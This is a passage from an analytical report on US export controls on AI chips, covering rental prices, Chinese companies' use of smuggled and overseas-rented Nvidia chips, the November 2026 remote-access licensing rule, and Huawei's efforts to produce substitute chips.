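The grey-market prices are rough, because the second price is the top of a range. They are still useful evidence, since a general fall in demand for AI chips would not also raise prices in China.

Some chip sellers also began to avoid companies with Chinese customers. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had limited Chinese business to less than half of its cloud partners' total, Downing reports. After the rule, some sellers refused to supply any neocloud that would rent even part of its capacity to a Chinese company, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Thousands of B300s came up for resale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies.

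Ronit Jain, who runs the start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers, which he did not name, had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in those weeks.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article of December 4, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. According to a summary of the article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule.

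At the $2.30 to $4.45 per GPU-hour that operators earn on five-year contracts, that $12.58 billion would rent 65,000 to 125,000 GPUs for five years. This is less than 1% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan estimated manufacturers would ship in 2026. SemiAnalysis may have missed some contracts, and some of the delayed business may go ahead if BIS grants licenses.

### How much of the fall came from the rule?

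B300 rents began falling too early for the rule to have started the decline. Ornn's index peaked in mid-October, a month before the announcement, and Jain also dates the first decline to October. Chinese companies rushed to reserve capacity in early November, which should have pushed rents up, but B300 rents kept falling.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad gives a rough idea of how much the rule could matter. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this rented power makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. Pilz and colleagues found that computers in China accounted for about 15% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset in March 2025. If both figures hold, Chinese companies rent about 4.5% of the world's AI computing power abroad.

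If all of that capacity went to other users, their supply would rise by less than 6%. Rents would fall by about 5% if the price elasticity of demand were −1, or 10% if it were −0.5. The effect on the open rental market could be larger, because large companies keep many of their chips for their own use. But Chinese tenants had not yet given up most of this capacity in November, since data centers had 90 days to get licenses. The rule alone is unlikely to explain a 24% fall in B300 rents.

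Large American tenants were also giving up capacity. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, and that SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market rate. That cluster alone is almost as large as SemiAnalysis's low estimate for all the business it counted. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some start-ups had also rented more than they needed.

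Companies renting out AI chips had another reason to cut prices, which was that more supply was coming. JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to reach 23.3 million in 2027, up 43% from the year before. Either side could end a SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX had to find customers quickly before the new chips arrived. Its price cut also mostly removed an extra charge for small customers, lowering their rates to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

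Credit had also tightened before the rule. In October, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh. A neocloud that has to pay such rates may buy fewer servers and cut rents to get cash from the ones it has. These responses could produce the unsold servers and falling rents that The Information described. The banks that put loans on hold in Southeast Asia, however, were reacting to the rule.

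Some servers may also have gone unsold because buyers had nowhere to put them. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data-center capacity among the reasons for the lower forecast, along with slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing. At about 480 GB300s per megawatt, 5.8 gigawatts would power about 2.8 million GB300s. While US data centers are delayed, American buyers may be unable to install chips diverted from Asia. American companies could avoid this problem by renting the chips where they already are, if they are willing to use data centers in Malaysia or Singapore.

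Buyers of new chips still faced long waits. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive and new GB300 orders 14 to 26 weeks. Renting a B300 or buying one secondhand was easier than in the spring. This was most likely to benefit start-ups that wanted large clusters for a short time, since SemiAnalysis had found that neoclouds rarely offered such short rentals.

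Rents were already falling for other reasons, and the rule probably pushed them down further. It could have a larger effect in 2027. Data-center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have until February 17, 2027, to get licenses or cut off their Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, estimates that 32% of data-center capacity in those countries is linked to China, and as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. American cloud companies may take over some of the vacated space.

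## How do Chinese companies reach restricted chips through smuggling and rental?

Chinese companies get restricted chips from smugglers and rent them in data centers abroad. Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand chips into China by the end of 2025. Renting chips abroad was generally legal until the United States began to require licenses for large rentals in November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

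### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, news reports and trade figures. The best-known estimate for 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It gives a median of about 140,000 chips, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year.

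The researchers modeled smuggling through small orders placed by shell companies and large orders placed by cloud companies acting as fronts. They assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew from those ranges. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable.

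The research group Epoch AI later extended the estimate through 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts every chip into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed. It reaches a total in two ways:

- From the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounts this for false or exaggerated claims, then assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result is a median of 530,000.
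- From the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers. The result is a median of 700,000.

Combining the two gives 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but the export-based estimate depends heavily on two disputed cases. Servers from the American company Supermicro account for 141,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents, and the Singapore company Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000. No court had ruled on the Supermicro allegations when Epoch AI made its estimate, and Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips.

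The main estimate for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Outsiders cannot check this figure because it comes from the firm's private model of chip production and destinations. The number of chips is also uncertain. That much power would run a million chips at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 720,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis's own figure of about 480 per megawatt. Those GB300s would do the work of about 1.7 million H100s. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a count of 1.5 million GPUs, which is probably too high because it would leave only one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking.

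| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100 equivalents | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100 equivalents | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Through November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1–1.7 million H100 equivalents | None given |

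SemiAnalysis also uses public trade figures, in which Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that gap exists because Taiwan and China record trade differently. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records a sale to Malaysia, while China records a purchase of Taiwanese goods. The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, but many could be ordinary servers that need no license.

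The prices of the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence. They averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that this trade will total at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight GPUs in each, that would be about 220,000 GPUs.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

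Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. These purchases add almost nothing to China's computing power, but they undermine the controls' original aim of keeping the chips out of military research.

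### Prosecutions

The largest American case concerns Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reports that agents arrested two of them and the third was a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to an intermediary that sent most of them on to China. They also allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

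The intermediary was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most known cases, an obscure company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for.

Other cases are smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI estimates that 1,776 of these chips reached China. At $30,000 each, those would be worth about $53 million, so much of the rest may never have arrived.

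Singapore authorities arrested three people in 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors there also accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

Once chips are inside China, US prosecutors can do little about them, and selling them there is not a crime under Chinese law. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which a company that distributes drones buys banned Nvidia servers from an arm of a business that sells liquor online, then rents them within China to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes the filings.

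### What black-market prices show

In 2024 restricted chips were expensive in China but not extremely scarce. One smuggler handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about twice the $25,000 manufacturers' price implied by Epoch AI's figures for other cases. But that September the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

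Downing reports that by November 9, 2026, a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market. If that price is for a standard server with eight GPUs, it comes to $350,000 per GPU and is about seven times the price of comparable servers in trade data, which is roughly $400,000.

The $350,000 black-market price works out to about $10 per GPU-hour over four years of constant use, excluding electricity. Renting a B300 on demand cost slightly less at the time, and long contracts cost less than half as much. A company would pay the black-market price only if it could not rent enough chips abroad or feared losing the ones it rented. But scarcity may not explain the whole price, because traders were stockpiling chips and sellers charge for the risk of getting caught.

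### Why renting abroad was legal

Until November 2026, US rules governed where a chip went, who received it and certain dangerous uses, but generally not who used it over a network. Since October 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a license to receive restricted chips anywhere in the world, so Alibaba could not buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia without one. But a Singaporean company could buy the same chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. This was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China and the customer was not under sanctions.

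Chinese companies rented chips mainly in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia was a major location. Some sent staff abroad instead of relying only on remote access. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025).

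Alibaba is the best-documented large customer. It rented chips in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed and reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald remarks that this made it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips, in which case Megaspeed would have needed a license to receive them. Whether the arrangement was legal therefore depended on details of ownership and control that a chip seller might never see.

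Nvidia knew that its partners rented chips to Chinese companies. In November 2026, shortly before the new rule, it began requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. This limited the Chinese share of each partner's business but not the amount, so a partner could double its Chinese business if it also doubled the rest.

### Megaspeed and the difficulty of checking

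Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell legal rental from smuggling. From 2023 to November 2025 the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. It said it rented them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025. It found about 86,000 GPUs but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it found there.

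If the 50,000 chips went to China, they would outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates had legally entered the mainland since December 2025. If they were in warehouses, someone could still have moved them later. An audit only shows where the chips are on the day of the visit, and the rules did not require regular checks afterward.

Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask about the case, and the Justice Department later took it over.

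Nvidia's public position changed as well. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements. Huang blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain and did not say that Nvidia had broken the law. But because the controls depend on what a seller knows, his testimony makes it harder for the company and its distributors to treat a suspiciously large order as routine.

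### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It adds two license requirements for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them:

- Sellers need a license to send chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know that it will give companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS reviews applications case by case.
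- Sellers need a license to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to be higher than normal there. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly.

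The exemption for American companies applies only to the requirement for the five countries. The table gives some hypothetical cases.

| Data center | Customers | License for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | A Chinese company renting 500 H100s | No: under the limit |
| Japanese company in Japan | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes: over the limit |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian companies only | Yes: one of the five countries |
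| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian companies only | No, but reports are due |
| American company in Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes: over the limit |

The first requirement also covers chips already abroad. If a data center buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

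BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep some of their overseas computing, but the limits of the exemption may be difficult to enforce. The same GPUs can run a video recommender one day and train a language model the next, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

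The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips. If a chip's designer is in a country that faces a license requirement, the rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is controlled.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without a license. The limit is lower for newer chips:

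| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips under the limit | Full 72-GPU racks under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | – |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 4 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 | 2 |

The rack figures hold even though Nvidia uses slightly faster versions of the chips in these racks. The limit is especially tight for the B300 because its TPP overstates its training speed. At 16-bit precision, 214 B300s do about as much work as 500 H100s.

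This is enough computing power for a small AI company but far too little to train a frontier model. The 384 A100s used to train Falcon-40B would total only about 1.9 million TPP. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100-hours in 2024, which would take more than four and a half years on 757 H100s.

BIS counts linked data centers as one because a cloud company might otherwise try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

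A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers. It could not easily train one large model across them, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each site. The limit therefore restricts training more than inference.

The rule also leaves a gap within the United States. It covers exports and transfers abroad, but Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from overseas.

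### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism concerns legal authority. The remote access bill that the House passed in January 2026 suggests that many lawmakers doubted the Commerce Department already had power over rental. Rather than regulate rental directly, BIS requires a license to ship a chip or change its use, and it treats the new control as "a logical extension" of the ban on sending chips to Chinese companies. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully, has not moved them and is only continuing to serve an existing customer. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier deployments "contestable".

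BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the agency relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip this step. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also lack the staff to enforce the new rule, which adds reviews of data centers around the world and of most chip sales to five countries. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what the agency spends on export enforcement in a year. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented in their experience.

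The rule reduces BIS's workload somewhat by exempting American companies in the five countries and requiring sellers and data centers to investigate their customers. CNAS argues that more money for enforcement would probably pay for itself through fines. It also recommends rewarding whistleblowers and using software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. This software would help against smuggling but not illegal rental, since a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

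Southeast Asian companies bear much of the burden. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a license for new chips even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while an American competitor nearby does not. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States also asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. BIS now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

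The evidence of diversion through the region is strong enough to justify closer checks there, but it does not explain why exemptions should depend on ownership, since American companies can also have careless or dishonest customers. The exemption still lets local businesses rent advanced chips from American clouds, though local cloud companies may lose them as customers.

Patel and colleagues object that the United States will now lose the advantages it had when Chinese companies rented chips abroad. American companies earned the profits, and the government could watch what Chinese developers were doing and cut them off almost instantly. The Megaspeed case casts doubt on how closely anyone was watching, but the government can cut off access, as the 90-day deadline shows. It cannot do this with a smuggled chip in China. If the rule pushes Chinese companies from rental to smuggling, some of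 their computing power will move beyond American control, and high black-market prices give smugglers a strong reason to supply the chips.

They also argue that access to Nvidia chips abroad made China slightly less eager to use its own. Losing that access should increase demand for Chinese chips, although Beijing was already blocking H200 imports to encourage domestic production. How much the rule helps Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they can make enough chips to meet the extra demand.

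## Can chips made in China fill the gap?

Chinese companies cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace the Nvidia chips they cannot buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Their combined rated computing power will equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. Many of the chips Huawei has sold so far contain processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and those supplies are running out.

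### What a substitute needs

Replacing an Nvidia chip requires a design, a factory that can manufacture it, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging that joins the memory to the processor, and software that developers can use. US and allied controls are much tighter on some of these than on others.

| Need | Chinese suppliers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin | Limits on American design software for companies on the Entity List |
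| Wafers | SMIC, and plants Huawei is building | The foreign direct product rule closes TSMC to Huawei; US, Dutch and Japanese rules restrict chipmaking machines |
| HBM | CXMT and the smaller XMC | The December 2024 limit on HBM, and limits on some tools for making it |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Few |
| Software | Huawei's CANN, its answer to Nvidia's CUDA | None that stops China from writing its own |

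China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent work there for decades. Five of the eight kinds of machine that Epoch AI lists for stacking chips face no export controls.

The wafer controls matter more. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its older machines use longer-wavelength light that cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits each pattern over several. Every extra exposure takes time and risks a misalignment. JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend AI chip takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest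 generation, fits about 224 million.

The controls on chipmaking machines also have gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ASML could still sell China an older scanner that can make 7-nanometer-class chips. Japan and the Netherlands often copy new American limits six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment.

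### Why Huawei's new chip is slower than its old one

Speeds in this table are relative to an H100, using 8-bit arithmetic where the chip supports it.

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.79 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 0.51 | 1,600 | 128 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.51 | 4,000 | 96 or 144 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4,000 | 96 |
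| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4,800 | 141 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2.3 | 8,000 | 288 |

The 950 is about a third slower at arithmetic than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says this may be a sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made most of the earlier chips.

Epoch AI also suspects manufacturing trouble. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. A bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, as in Epoch AI's example, then at the same rate of defects about 18% of the 910C's dies would work and about 35% of the 950's. SMIC could also fit more of the smaller dies on a wafer, so it would get over three times as many good ones. A wafer of 950s would then supply about twice as much computing power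 as a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 is slower.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions because of memory. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. The 950DT, with much faster memory, is for writing the answer. Huawei says both use its own HBM. But Epoch AI concludes, partly from a picture said to show the chip, that the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT can make in large quantities.

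*China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the 950PR runs models 2.87 times as fast as the H20. That is plausible for reading prompts, since the 950PR has over three times the H20's arithmetic speed. But the H20 should be faster at writing answers for a few users at a time, because its memory has 2.5 times the 950PR's bandwidth.

Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 960, should be close in arithmetic speed to Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024. Huawei plans for the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, and AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first version is due in early 2027.

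### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia can use copper cables within its rack, but Huawei needs optical links between racks, which use more power and fail more often.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's NVL72 with early Blackwell chips draws about 145. The CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the peak speed at 16-bit precision, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips and 3.9 times as much power, so each operation takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

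China can afford the extra electricity that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses. One system draws about 317 kilowatts more than Nvidia racks with matching performance, which adds roughly $220,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the system itself costs millions. Supplying enough chips is harder. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

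Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, whose combined peak speed equals that of about 4,100 H100s. Any GPU in an NVL72 can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data going from one group to another passes through shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to chips that are close together. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

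### Foreign dies and stockpiled memory

Huawei got most of its early supply by evading or anticipating the controls. It used an intermediary to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which could no longer legally make them for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the dies' combined computing power at about that of a million H100s, far more than smugglers had brought into China by then.

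These dies could account for nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips would have required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but these totals do not show that it could have supplied Huawei by itself.

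Chinese companies also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). News of the coming US limit on HBM circulated for months before the government announced it on December 2, 2024, and full compliance wasn't required until about four weeks later. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in those four weeks. Including earlier deliveries and stacks from other suppliers, China accumulated 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

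China's replacement for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not ready. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that as few as 20% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable. According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, SK Hynix's usable share is about 70%, and CXMT's version performs more like the older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory and were buying some through unofficial channels at several times the normal price.

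### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese makers) | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The higher figures for 2025 are more convincing. A later count in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* puts Huawei's shipments at 812,000 chips, about half of all Chinese-designed AI chips sold in China that year. T-Head shipped 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon about 116,000 each. Epoch AI's similar estimate adds less support than an independent count would, because it combines other analysts' figures for Huawei. The Commerce Department's lower estimate may have been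 of what China could make by itself, without the TSMC dies.

The two forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because of memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues assumed that an Ascend needed HBM and that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks. Epoch AI's total includes the 950PR, which gets around the shortage by using slower memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with non-HBM memory, equal to 379,000 H100s
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, equal to 339,000
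- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, equal to 121,000
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, equal to 40,000

The third figure now looks high. On November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Without those 240,000 chips, the total would be about 760,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figures for smuggled memory are speculative.

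Counting chips also makes Huawei's output seem to grow faster than it does. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output had the computing power of about 575,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, but their total computing power rises by only about 50%.

Some analysts think wafers are the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited output is a more immediate problem than design. Cambricon alone wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Wafers and HBM can both limit production at once, because Huawei's 950PR needs SMIC's wafers but no HBM, while its 950DT needs both. More wafers may come from Huawei's own plants. According to Geopolitechs, the Financial Times reported that three were under construction and would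 together exceed SMIC's capacity on comparable lines.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and should have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 to 9 times, because TSMC's processes improve and SMIC can't match them. By 2028, the limits on chipmaking machines would hold Huawei back more than the limit on memory.

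### Training models on Chinese chips

Moving a trained model to a new chip is fairly easy. Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and any of them can fail. Few Chinese developers say exactly which chips they used.

Huawei has trained its own large models on its Ascend chips. In April 2025 it described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascends with 13.2 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 10²⁵ operations. The largest models of the time probably needed at least 20 times as many. A month later Huawei described a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascends. The chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, and the engineers had to work hard to reduce the time the chips spent exchanging data.

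Other developers reported similar trouble. The AI company iFlytek said in 2025 that Ascend 910Bs were at first only 20% as efficient as Nvidia chips at training its reasoning model, but that months of work with Huawei raised this to nearly 80%. In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascends.

The best-known failure was DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia. The technical report for its later V4 model names both Nvidia GPUs and Ascends, according to *华为AI芯片来时的路*, a Chinese article on Ascend's history. This does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends, since it could have used them for other work. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government had to withdraw demands that companies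 train on domestic chips.

The software is improving. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its low-level programming tools for Ascends. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software ecosystem already mature and expects DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, but Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The release narrows that gap for DeepSeek, but companies without engineers as skilled as DeepSeek's may still find Ascends hard to use.

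### Did the controls create the industry?

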